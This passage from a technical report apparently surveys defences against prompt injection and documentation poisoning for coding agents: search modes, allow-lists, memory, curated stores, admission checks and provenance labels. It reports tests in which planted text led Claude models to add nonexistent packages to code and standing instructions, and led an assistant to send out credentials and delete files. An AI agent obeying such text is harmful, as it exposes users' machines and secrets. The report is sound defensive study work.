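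The restriction on browsing can also lead users to a less protected route. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar cache-only setting, which is on by default in some regulated workspaces. If a page isn't in the cache, OpenAI suggests that users may need to provide the material themselves or switch to live search. A user who pastes in the missing page puts the website's current text into the context. Lockdown Mode also leaves file uploads and memory unchanged, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex.

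### Cached, indexed and live search in Codex

OpenAI's *Config basics* lists three modes for web search in Codex. Cached search, the default for local tasks, returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. Live search fetches current pages, and the third mode turns the search tool off. OpenAI says that cached search reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live content, but doesn't say by how much. It also says that users should still treat the results as untrusted.

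That advice is worth following because a cache prevents cloaking at the moment of reading but can keep instructions that were on the page when the crawler visited. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions in Common Crawl's saved pages. Saving a page does not check it for them, though OpenAI may filter its index in ways it doesn't describe.

*Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, Vaughan's independent guide, describes the cached results as "curated by OpenAI", but OpenAI's documentation refers only to an index that OpenAI maintains. The difference matters because a programmer who thinks somebody has vetted the results may let the agent act on them without checking them.

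Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar service. AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool that searches a snapshot of web content held inside AWS, so by default no request data leaves AWS for retrieval. The service is therefore local in the same sense as Lockdown Mode. It is also partly labelled, because each result comes with a title, an address and an extract, but AWS doesn't claim to have reviewed the pages. Operators can also grant a permission for reaching the external web. This currently has no effect because every lookup uses the snapshot, but AWS says a future release may use the permission to fetch live pages. An operator who grants it now because it seems harmless could later find that lookups are no longer local.

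Defaults matter because many operators never change them. If a user gives Codex full access to the computer, web search switches from cached to live unless the user has chosen a search mode. The agent with the fewest limits on its actions then also reads the widest range of strangers' text, a combination Meta warns against in its Rule of Two. Live search is also the default for developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's Agents API or Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Web search* page for the first and its *Web search* guide for the second. The Responses API has a setting that limits search to cached results, but an older preview version of the search tool ignores it and behaves as if live access were on.

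A Codex release of 22 June 2026 added a further mode called indexed search. Vaughan describes it in *Indexed Web Search*, a third-party account based on OpenAI's changelog and published code. He explains that search queries run live, but the agent can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's server approves. OpenAI decides which addresses to approve using its own content policies and indexing, and users can't add to the list. This probably blocks attempts to smuggle a secret out inside a web address, because OpenAI is unlikely to have approved an address invented for that purpose. But the search results still bring fresh text from the open web into the context, and Vaughan acknowledges that the extracts in them can contain injections. He rates the risk of indexed search as low and that of cached search as minimal, but cites no tests to support these ratings.

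*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal policy that allows the company's own staff to use only cached search. A separate network policy lists permitted destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. The search restriction suggests that OpenAI thinks the risk of live pages outweighs their benefit for its own programmers, but it doesn't measure how well the cache works.

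### Domain allow-lists

An allow-list restricts an agent to named websites. OpenAI's Responses API accepts up to 100 domains on the list and also allows their subdomains. For the coding agent, the list might contain the library's own site and the programming language's official documentation.

With an allow-list, the operator chooses which websites the agent may read but doesn't see the text, which can change at any time. When used with live search, an allow-list provides neither of the first two properties. It works well for a site written by a few known people, but if a site is open to the public, anyone with an account can write text that the agent may read.

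Vaughan calls allow-lists the most effective defence against prompt injection through web search, yet the sample lists in both his guides include github.com. Anyone can publish on GitHub, and the attacker behind the fake Python library had ten repositories there. An agent restricted to Vaughan's list couldn't have opened the fraudulent documentation site, but it could have read the repositories that promoted it. Allowing a domain also allows its subdomains, which creates a similar problem. Some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, so an operator who allows the company's domain allows every customer's site.

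Codex has separate domain rules for an agent's searches and for the commands it runs. The command rules are more exact, and can cover a single host, only its subdomains, or both. They still rely on DNS to connect a domain name to a machine. The name's owner can change which machine it points to just after Codex has checked it, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk without eliminating it, and advises operators facing attackers who might do this to also enforce limits at a lower layer of the network.

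Allow-lists are more useful when combined with a cache. OpenAI's Agents API lets a developer set cached search and a list of allowed domains in the same tool, so the agent reads only saved copies of pages from chosen sites. This is perhaps the closest an operator can get to a local curated store without building one. But OpenAI decides when to save a page, and the operator cannot review the saved text before the agent reads it.

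### An agent's own memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. Even when these notes sit on the user's own machine and the agent reads them without contacting anyone, they may be less safe than a store of manuals, because the agent writes them itself from whatever it was reading at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, memory in Codex is off by default. Once the user turns it on, Codex generates memories from past conversations and adds them to the context of later ones. It also uses conversations in which the agent searched the web or called an MCP tool to generate memories, unless the user changes a setting to exclude them.

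Suppose the coding agent reads the false size limit on a web page in March and notes it as a fact about the library. In April the operator disconnects the agent from the web and installs a reviewed store. The false limit can still enter the context from memory, now in the agent's own words and perhaps without the web address. Losing track of an untrusted origin in this way is called laundering. An operator who introduces a store should therefore clear any memories from earlier web sessions, or at least keep new ones from forming in sessions that use outside text. Clearing memories also deletes useful notes, such as those about the programmer's preferences.

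### Zscaler's tests on 26 models

Zscaler tested two real campaigns on 26 language models. Its researchers built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and told it to help developers with coding problems by reading documentation and deciding which tools to use. They set no spending limit so they could measure the worst case. All tests ran in a sandbox with no real money.

Four of the 26 models made the payment on the fake library site: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing web access with a store of reviewed documentation would have stopped this attack for every model, because the store would have had no page on the fake library and the agent could not have reached the checkout. The agent would also have had no answer, which was the right outcome in this case.

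The second campaign used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to disregard their earlier directions and rank the site as the leading source for searches about DeBank. The page's metadata falsely named DeBank's real domain as the publisher. For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which web addresses were trustworthy for DeBank, giving them the text of the pages. It tried three conditions:

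| What the model received | Models that judged the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official DeBank address | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| The fake site and the official DeBank site | 0 of 26 |

Zscaler concludes that the attack depends heavily on context and that results improve when the model has a known good reference. This fits the case for a local store, since a reviewed document with DeBank's real address would be such a reference. The conclusion seems plausible because a model can more easily reject a site's false claim to be official when it has the real address.

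However, the numbers are too small to establish this. Each of the first two conditions differs from the third by only one failure, and Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model. Even if the 26 models were a random sample of all models, a true failure rate of about 11% would produce no failures one time in twenty. Zscaler also sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but no obvious interest in favouring reference documents.

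The experiment's design is a bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about stores. Zscaler's researchers supplied the official site by hand, whereas a real store would need to contain the right document and the agent would have to retrieve it at the right moment. The fake page was also in the context in all three conditions, so the results apply only to an agent that checks web pages against a trusted source. An agent that reads only from a store would never have seen the fake page. Zscaler also used the reference only to test which site the models trusted, and didn't test whether genuine documentation would have kept the four failing models from paying.

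A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks, once with live web search and once with a curated store, and count both successful attacks and completed tasks. It would also have to let the attackers try to get their text into the store, because otherwise the store would show no successful attacks only because nobody had attacked it.

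## How a curated store can be poisoned, and what admission checks catch

Most curated stores begin as copies of web pages, because software projects publish their documentation on the web. An attacker who can't reach the agent during a session can therefore target admission, the step at which the operator checks a document and accepts it into the store. This takes more patience, but a false upload size limit in the store misleads every agent that asks about uploads until someone removes it, whereas on a live page it misleads agents only while the page is up. Programmers may also be quicker to believe the stored copy, since somebody has supposedly checked it.

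### Five ways into a store

Many documentation collections accept text from the public, so an attacker can submit a manual page that is correct except for one malicious sentence, and a maintainer may approve it.

An attacker can compromise a publisher by taking over the account or website of someone the operator has good reason to trust. Google Cloud reports that a group it calls UNC6780 carried out many such attacks on open-source software between February and May 2026, mostly to steal credentials. The group tampered with code, but whoever controls a project's account can often change its manual too.

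A snapshot can also capture a bad edit. If someone changes a public wiki page and another editor restores it an hour later, a store whose operator copied the page during that hour keeps the bad version until the next refresh. If the operator copies the page at a random moment once every T hours, the chance of capturing an edit that stays up for d hours is d/T, or about 4% for a one-hour edit and a daily refresh.

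An attacker is much more likely to succeed if they know when a store's source will be copied. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that outsiders could predict when Wikipedia's regular snapshots would copy a given article. A bad edit made just before then would enter the snapshot even if volunteers soon undid it. The paper was about training data, but a store built from the same snapshots has the same weakness. It proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying the copy so that volunteers had time to undo bad edits.

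In an automatic crawl, software follows links and admits whatever it finds. One likely target is llms.txt, a file that some website owners publish to give AI systems a short map of the site, with a note about each page listed. According to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, 2.54% of the files it examined came from parked domains, addresses with no real site behind them, that were promoting themselves to agents. Another 1.20% matched a list of spam words, and a small share contained instructions to the model reading them. A crawler that admitted every such file would collect a fair amount of junk and a few attacks.

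Agents can also write their own findings into a store. If an agent discovers that the upload function rejects certain file names, it can save a note so that the next agent doesn't have to rediscover this. Ng (2026), in *Context for Coding Agents*, describes a tool that lets agents save such notes, and a planned feature, not yet built when he wrote, that would let different agents share them. Like an agent's memory, these notes can repeat false claims from web pages, so an attacker can poison the store without having access to it.

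### Context Hub

Ng was announcing Context Hub, an open-source collection of API documentation for coding agents. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, and maintainers decide which to merge.

In March 2026 the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what a poisoned document could do once it was in a curated store, and he describes the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He has an interest in the outcome because he develops LAP, a rival tool that builds its documentation from official specifications and takes no public contributions. But he had little room to interpret the results in his favour, because a script searched the agents' files for exact text and he published the counts for every combination of settings.

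Shmueli wrote guides to two payment-related services, Plaid Link and Stripe Checkout. Each guide referred to a software package that didn't exist and included an instruction for the agent to record it as a project standard in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the coding agent reads in later sessions. He ran each of three Claude models ten times per service at each of four effort settings, for a total of 240 isolated runs.

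| Model | Wrote the fake package into the project's code files | Added it to the standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

If an attacker had registered the package's name, their code could have run on the programmer's machine as soon as the programmer installed the project's dependencies. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package and also added it to the project in the same run. Opus never added the package to the code, but in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs it recorded the package in the standing instructions, where a weaker model might find it later.

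These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Shmueli's system prompt told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation. He ran no comparison without that instruction. He also never submitted the guides to the real collection. The agents read them from a local disk without contacting Context Hub's servers, so the experiment in effect tested a poisoned local store, and keeping the documents local gave no protection.

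The experiment doesn't measure how likely a maintainer was to accept the guides. Shmueli said that documentation contributions merged quickly, some of them by core team members, according to SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*. He found no sign of automated scanning but couldn't rule out internal checks. LAP adds that three proposed security fixes, including one to verify document integrity, had received no review, and that contributors could label their own documents "official".

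A maintainer can read a short guide in a few minutes, so a quick merge doesn't prove careless reading. But to catch Shmueli's guides, the maintainer would also have had to look up each package and notice that one didn't exist.

### Context7 and ContextCrush

Context7, run by Upstash, also supplies documentation to coding agents. It let library owners write custom rules to help AI assistants interpret their documentation. The security company Noma found that the service passed these rules to agents unchanged, and named the flaw ContextCrush. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that an attacker needed only a GitHub account to register a library and write its rules. In Noma's test, planted rules led an assistant to send out files containing credentials and then delete files from the user's machine.

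Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026, and five days later Upstash deployed a fix that sanitised the rules. Infosecurity Magazine reported no known evidence that anyone had exploited it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an August entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected by the flaw. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates the severity at 6.4 out of 10, or medium, although the magazine had called the flaw critical. The rating's breakdown lists no harm to Context7 itself and high harm to the systems connected to it, as one would expect of a poisoned store.

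A filter that rejected all instructions would have made the custom rules useless, because their purpose was to give instructions. Operators who copy documentation from such a service can avoid the problem by leaving out any field meant to instruct agents.

Context7 still accepts submissions from anyone. Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7* describes how the service checks them. Two rounds of automated screening look for prompt injections. Each library also gets a trust score, which affects its ranking. For code repositories, the score depends on factors such as stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), followers and account age. A library receives a "verified" mark if its trust score is at least 9, if it is among the 100 most used and scores at least 6, or if its owner claims it.

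The trust score mostly measures popularity, which attackers can fake, as Noma's researchers pointed out. The third way of becoming verified is weaker still, because it confirms only who controls the library. An attacker could presumably claim their own library and get it verified.

Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* explains that the service does not index content that its classifier flags, which keeps that content from reaching agents through the service. The classifier checks for injection attempts and signs of malware, and a document can state a false size limit without containing either.

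Upstash also offers an edition of Context7 that runs inside a customer's own network. This keeps the customer's queries private, but agents can still use the public catalogue. An operator who installs it has a local store but does not control who writes the text.

### How little poison a store needs

Chang and colleagues planted only one document for each question, and its tuned text nearly always reached the top results. The attacker didn't need to see the other documents in the collection. Collections of 36,000 and 5.4 million documents were about equally vulnerable.

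The quality of the competing documents mattered more. With longer tuned text, the attack typically succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on two harder collections, but it failed more often when several genuine documents closely matched the question. In one of these collections, the fifth-best genuine document's similarity to the question averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. So a store with six good pages on the upload function is probably harder to poison on that subject than a store with one.

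Chang and colleagues tested one embedding model on 11 collections, but compared eight models on only a single collection of financial questions. Text tuned for one model didn't always work on another, and in the worst pairing they mention, it reached the top results only 10% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a store uses is therefore at some disadvantage.

The team also tried three defences: rewording the question, filtering out unnatural text and hiding random words. An attacker who adapted could get past all three. The team didn't test systems that combine keyword and embedding search, or systems that rerank the results with a second method, but they say these might reduce the risk.

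Once the planted text is in the context, its effect depends on the agent. In one test, a single poisoned email was meant to make GPT-4o run code that would send out the user's private keys. A single agent ran the code in at most 4% of attempts, but a group of cooperating agents did so in up to 80%. Chang and colleagues think this may be because the agent that ran the code never saw the email and treated the request as coming from a trusted teammate. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Operators who split a task between agents still shouldn't assume that the group will be as cautious as a single agent.

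An attack that plants false facts doesn't need this kind of cooperation. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, planted documents that supported a wrong answer to a chosen question. Chang and colleagues report that one such document was enough to produce the attacker's answer to 58% of questions with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. PoisonedRAG gave the model one set of search results and one chance to answer. An agent that can search again might notice that other sources disagree.

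*Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the business software company Salesforce, tests whether agents notice false documents. The researchers ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 difficult questions that take several searches to answer. For each question, they took a wrong answer that another model had given and generated a document supporting it.

With the document placed directly in the search results, the agents gave the wrong answer about 80% of the time. It made little difference whether it appeared in the first search or the fifth. The agents then searched less and reported more confidence. They often looked for supporting evidence, failed to find any, and gave the false answer anyway.

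The researchers then mixed the false documents into a local collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, and the agents had to find them by keyword search. With one false document per question, the larger model gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Salesforce also tried a less targeted version, with three documents per question that each supported only part of the false answer, and the larger model gave the attacker's answer 18.5% of the time.

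These questions were much harder than most documentation lookups. Even with a clean collection, the larger model got nearly four in five of them wrong, so there was rarely a correct answer for a plausible false one to displace. An agent looking up an upload limit might do better, because it would often find the genuine manual page beside the false one. But the results give no reason to expect agents to detect false documents on their own, so most of the checking has to happen before a document enters the store.

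### What each admission control closes

Government agencies recommend several of these controls for AI data in general. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners advise organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, detect changes with hashes and digitally sign trusted revisions. The US Department of Defense published guidance on AI supply chain risks in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

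An operator can start by listing the publishers whose documents the store will accept. For the upload function, that might be only the library's maintainers. This excludes anonymous contributions and most of what an open crawl would collect. It does not stop an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account, and it works only if the operator confirms who the publisher is. LAP recommends that publishers prove they own their web domain, because Context Hub let contributors simply declare a document official.

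Hashes and signatures protect a document after someone has approved or published it. If the operator records a hash at admission, they can detect any later change to the stored file by comparing hashes. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, because nobody else should have the private key used to create it. This stops impostors unless they steal the key, but it doesn't catch mistakes in a document the publisher signs.

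Operators will often have no publisher's signature to check. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) audited 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and found 110 that published an llms.txt file. None had a signature or any other control that would detect a change to the file. An operator can still hash the copy they admit, but the hash can't reveal tampering that happened before they copied the file.

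A document can also become dangerous without changing, if an attacker registers a package or domain name that it points to. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and other Fortune 500 firms, and found 120 sites whose documentation for AI systems pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report, from a Fortune 500 company, arrived within an hour, and a few dozen followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had carried out some of the installations.

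The companies' documents were genuine, so they would have passed checks against a list of named publishers, a signature and a hash. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives possible reasons for the missing names, such as copying errors and packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned. To catch missing names, the operator has to extract every package name and web address from a document and check who owns each one. This check would also have caught Shmueli's fake packages. The operator should repeat it periodically, because an owner can give up a name after the document is admitted.

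Human review is the main defence against malicious contributions, and may also catch a bad edit or a compromised publisher. The reviewer usually needs to read only what has changed since the last approved version. An instruction to email a password file would stand out, but a change in an upload limit from 5 megabytes to 50 would not, unless the reviewer knew the true limit. With software documentation, the reviewer can often test a claim, in this case by uploading a 6-megabyte file to see whether it is accepted.

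Removing hidden text takes little effort and eliminates many of the instructions that an automatic crawl would pick up, since most of those Khodayari and colleagues found were in places a browser never displays. It would not have caught the fake package in Shmueli's guides, because the package appeared in ordinary installation commands and code samples.

A waiting period helps when other people are likely to find the problem first. The operator holds a new version for a few days and admits it only if the publisher hasn't withdrawn or corrected it. Waiting one day would have avoided three recent attacks on software packages. The Next Web reports that attackers controlled a package from the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes in April 2026, and the PyTorch Lightning package for 42 minutes a few days later. Two malicious releases of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes in March,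 according to The Hacker News, and may still have exposed more than 2,100 organisations.

People probably take longer to notice a bad document than malware, because malware scanners don't detect false statements. Many of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found had been online for at least a year, so no practical waiting period would have caught them. Waiting also delays genuine corrections.

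If these controls fail, an operator who has kept earlier versions can roll back to the last good one as soon as someone discovers the poison. But this repairs only the store. In Shmueli's test, the agents copied the fake package into project files, and those copies would remain after the operator removed the guide. The operator therefore also needs a record of which agents read the bad version, so that someone can check the work they did with it.

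An agent's own notes need separate treatment. They come from the operator's own system, so they would pass a check on publishers, and they normally contain no hidden text. The simplest solution is to deny agents write access to the store. If their notes are valuable, the operator can keep them in a separate folder until a person has reviewed them and traced each claim to a source.

### Whether review can keep up

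*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (Trail of Bits, 2025) argues that scanning only the first version of an MCP server misses anything malicious in a later update, and that manually approving every update would be a big undertaking. Trail of Bits built a tool that automatically checks each message before it reaches the model.

Upstash reports that it reviews user complaints about Context7, its public service, almost daily and has updated or disabled hundreds of repositories as a result. These reviews are useful, but they happen after the documents have entered the collection. Before admission, Upstash relies on software checks and blocks text that its detector flags with high confidence.

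Automatic screening works poorly when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. If a screen wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages, it would produce roughly 1,240 false alarms for every page with planted instructions. Nobody could investigate them all, so the operator would have to make the screen less sensitive, and it would miss more attacks. A service that attackers target directly will contain a higher share of poisoned documents, which makes each alarm more likely to be real.

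A store for a single team is much smaller. If the team's software depends on 40 libraries and each changes five pages of documentation a month, a reviewer spending two minutes per change would need just under seven hours a month. A company could spare that time to protect an agent with access to valuable data, though someone working alone probably couldn't. Two minutes is enough to read a change but not always to test it, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may stop reading closely.

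Several teams could share one store and divide the reviewing, which would give them more time for each document. But one reviewer's mistake would then affect every team, and attackers would have more reason to target the store, as they do with any service that supplies documentation to many agents.

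## Provenance labels as information for the model and the ranking

Even a carefully reviewed store usually contains documents that deserve different amounts of trust, such as a software library's official manual, a tutorial by an outside programmer and an answer copied from a public forum. A provenance label is metadata that records where a document came from, when, through whom and in what version. The agent's software can show this label to the model, use it to rank passages, or use it to block certain actions even if the model proposes them.

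### What a label contains

A label for the manual's page on uploads might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Uploads page of the library's official manual |
| Publisher | The library's maintainers, who have proved that they own the manual's web domain |
| Dates | Published 2 September 2026; copied 14 September 2026 |
| Version | Applies to version 4.2 of the library |
| Hash | One code for the page as downloaded and one for the text as stored |
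| Reviewer | The team member who approved the page, with the date of approval |
| Trust tier | Official documentation, the highest of three tiers |
| Changes made | Removed menus and hidden text; left the wording alone |

Removing hidden text changes the file, so the operator needs one hash for the publisher's page and another for the stored text. The trust tier depends only on the document's origin. In this store, the tutorial might go in the middle tier and the forum answer in the lowest.

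PROV-DM, a general standard for such records, has existed since 2013 and describes entities, activities and agents. Here, the manual page is an entity, copying and reviewing it are activities, and the publisher and reviewer are agents. Wang and colleagues cite PROV-DM as an influence on their survey, which separates how a record came to exist from how it is protected against later changes. Few of the systems in the survey are reported to have any protection that would reveal tampering.

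Agents usually retrieve passages rather than whole documents, so each passage needs its own link to the label. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a store in which every passage carries identifiers for its document, source, version and the batch in which it arrived. If the operator learns that someone has stolen a publisher's password, the software can hide everything from that publisher at once, without rebuilding the store. Hiding too much removes good documents, but related poisoned text may stay visible if the operator hides too little.

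Text that software derives from a document needs the label too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a retrieval system that gives the model both passages and short descriptions extracted from the documents. A filter that excluded every document whose hash was missing from an approved list blocked all the poisoned passages, but it didn't check the descriptions, so poison still reached the model through them. The wording of a genuine amendment that was missing from the list also reached the model this way in 14 of 16 measurable cases.

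### What a correct label leaves open

A label can be accurate in every field even when the document is wrong. For example, the maintainers may have mistyped the upload limit, and the anonymous forum answer may give the right one. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, a study of false memories in agents, points out that labels are practical because the software can record which channel a text came through without anyone having to know whether the text is true.

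A digital signature shows that a document is authentic, but not that the signer was honest. *RAGShield* (2026), a defence for government document systems, rejects any document without a valid signature, which stops outsiders but not an insider with a signing key. According to Xu and colleagues, an insider who altered figures succeeded as often with the signature check as with no defence.

RAGShield therefore also compares each figure across independent sources. If k sources report a figure, the check tolerates up to (k − 1)/2 dishonest sources, rounded down, so with five sources, two can be dishonest. This would help little with the upload limit, because the maintainers are often the only independent source and everyone else copies from them.

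The operator's software also has to write the label and store it where the document's author can't change it, because an author can misstate the source. The fake DeBank site in Zscaler's tests named the real company as its publisher. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) assumes that the system attaches a source identifier when a document arrives and that an attacker controls only the document's content. Xu and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker can't modify provenance records. Aegis, the memory software that Karunanidhi tested, lets a program give its text a lower trust level than the program's own but never a higher one.

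### Showing the label to the model

The simplest way to use a label is to print it above the passage, so that the model reads "official manual, version 4.2" before the upload limit. The label enters the context as more text, so it protects the agent only if the model gives it more weight than any claims the passage contains about itself.

In 2024, researchers proposed two general methods for making a model treat text according to its source. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy trains the model to prioritise the system prompt over user messages, and user messages over tool results.

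Defences that label untrusted text, such as spotlighting, looked better in early tests than in later ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on a model with spotlighting succeeded about 1% of the time when they came from a fixed set, and more than 95% when the attacker adapted them to the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests this is because developers had generally designed and tested such defences against fixed collections of handwritten attacks.

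*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained with it. An attack that was already public scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, where 1 means it always worked. Current models resist injection much better, but they may do so by recognising familiar attacks, in which case a label showing the text's origin would add little.

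Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for evidence of this inside the models. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, such as user and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the surrounding markers from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only from differences caused by the markers.

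The researchers then wrapped real user messages in tool markers. The probe still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%, which suggests that the markers did not control how the model represented the text. A plain statement in the text about who had written it could also shift the result. In 1,000 simulated attempts to steal a file, the success rate was 2% when the probe scored the planted command as least like user text, and 70% when it scored the command as most like user text.

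These results come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent roles more reliably. The theft experiment's result is a correlation, which other differences in wording could partly explain. Still, relying on a printed label to stop an attack would be unwise, particularly since a malicious document can contain a fake label.

Labels may be more useful when two documents simply disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that contradicted each other about an invented person, building or product. They recorded the probability of each answer with no sources shown, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change:

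source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

If a model's probability for answer A rises from 50% to 70% when a government agency supplies A and a social media user supplies B, its preference for the agency is 0.2. Government sources generally had the strongest effect, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

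Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source available. An operator who labels only some documents could therefore make the others less persuasive, including an official manual that somebody forgot to label.

Models could reverse these preferences when the less credible source's claim appeared more than once. If the store holds one manual page with the 5-megabyte limit and three forum answers with the 50-megabyte limit, the model may choose the wrong figure even if all four are labelled correctly. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. An operator can also remove duplicate claims from the store, which requires no access to the model.

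Asking a model to judge sources for itself seems to help less. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers, and its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The best result for labels comes from J. Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a simple note on credibility was the most effective defence they tested, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*. On this evidence, labels are easy enough to add that they are worth including, but an operator shouldn't expect them to withstand an attacker who writes with them in mind.

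### Building origin into the transformer

A model could instead receive the label through a separate input that text can't imitate. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposed carrying priority levels inside the model's layers. The design that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 adds the text's origin to the attention calculation.

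The application assigns each token to one of four "rings". Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 the model's own earlier output, ring 2 the user's text and other permitted content, and ring 3 untrusted outside content. The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's usual vector. It then calculates attention scores as

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

The first term is the ordinary attention score, calculated from vectors for tokens i and j, and r_i and r_j are the tokens' rings. B is a table of learned numbers that starts at zero for most pairs of rings but has a large negative value when a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to a token in ring 3. The model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so subtracting a hypothetical 10 from a score would multiply its weight by about 0.00005 before rescaling. An attacker can choose the words in ring 3 but can't move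 them to another ring.

With no defence, Llama 3 8B followed the planted instruction in 21.3% of attacks unlike those in its training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training examples lowered this to 2.3%, and the full design lowered it to 0.03%. When Zhang and colleagues set B to zero in the finished model, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time across four test sets, so most of the protection came from B. Attackers who could inspect the model's weights and adapt their text still succeeded less than 2% of the time.

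The design suppresses everything in ring 3, including any fact the agent needs. In the training examples, only the planted instruction was in ring 3, and the document around it was in ring 2. An operator can't separate the two on a real web page without knowing which sentence an attacker planted. Putting the whole page in ring 3 would suppress the upload limit along with any attack, while putting it in ring 2 would let both through.

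Zhang and colleagues checked the model's general usefulness with 805 open-ended prompts. A judge preferred the modified Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time. But this test doesn't measure how well the model answers when the information it needs is in ring 3. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest adding more rings, for example separate ones for trusted and untrusted documents.

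A curated store would fit that arrangement well, because admission gives the operator grounds for putting a document in a permitted ring. However, a false upload limit that passed review would also be in a permitted ring, and the design does nothing to reduce its influence there.

### Using the label to rank passages

Software can also use labels to favour trusted passages before the model reads anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a reliability value for each source to the ranking, and limits its conclusions to cases where source type identifies the unreliable documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) uses a provenance weight in a three-layer defence. The full defence reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1% when attackers didn't adapt to it and false documents were a minority of those retrieved.

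Karunanidhi tested what happens when trust labels don't match whether the content is true. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Karunanidhi works for the company that develops Aegis. Aegis gives agents a persistent memory, so the experiment concerns stored conversations rather than a reviewed reference collection. Most of the findings are unfavourable to Aegis, so commercial interest is less likely to have shaped them.

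The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question appears somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stored each exchange as a separate memory and retrieved 15 memories per question. Claude Sonnet 5 then had to answer from those memories or abstain. For each of 120 questions, another model wrote a false answer and three short exchanges that repeated it in wording close to the question's. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false memories gave the number as 15.

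These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the collection and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. They filled three of the 15 places in the retrieved context (20%), and one of them ranked first for every question. The attack used no special optimisation, so a more skilled attacker could probably do more damage.

Aegis screens text before storing it, and in a separate test its screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections. The screening rejected none of the 360 false memories, which contained no instructions to detect, so the ranking was the only remaining defence.

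### How much similarity trust can outweigh

Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

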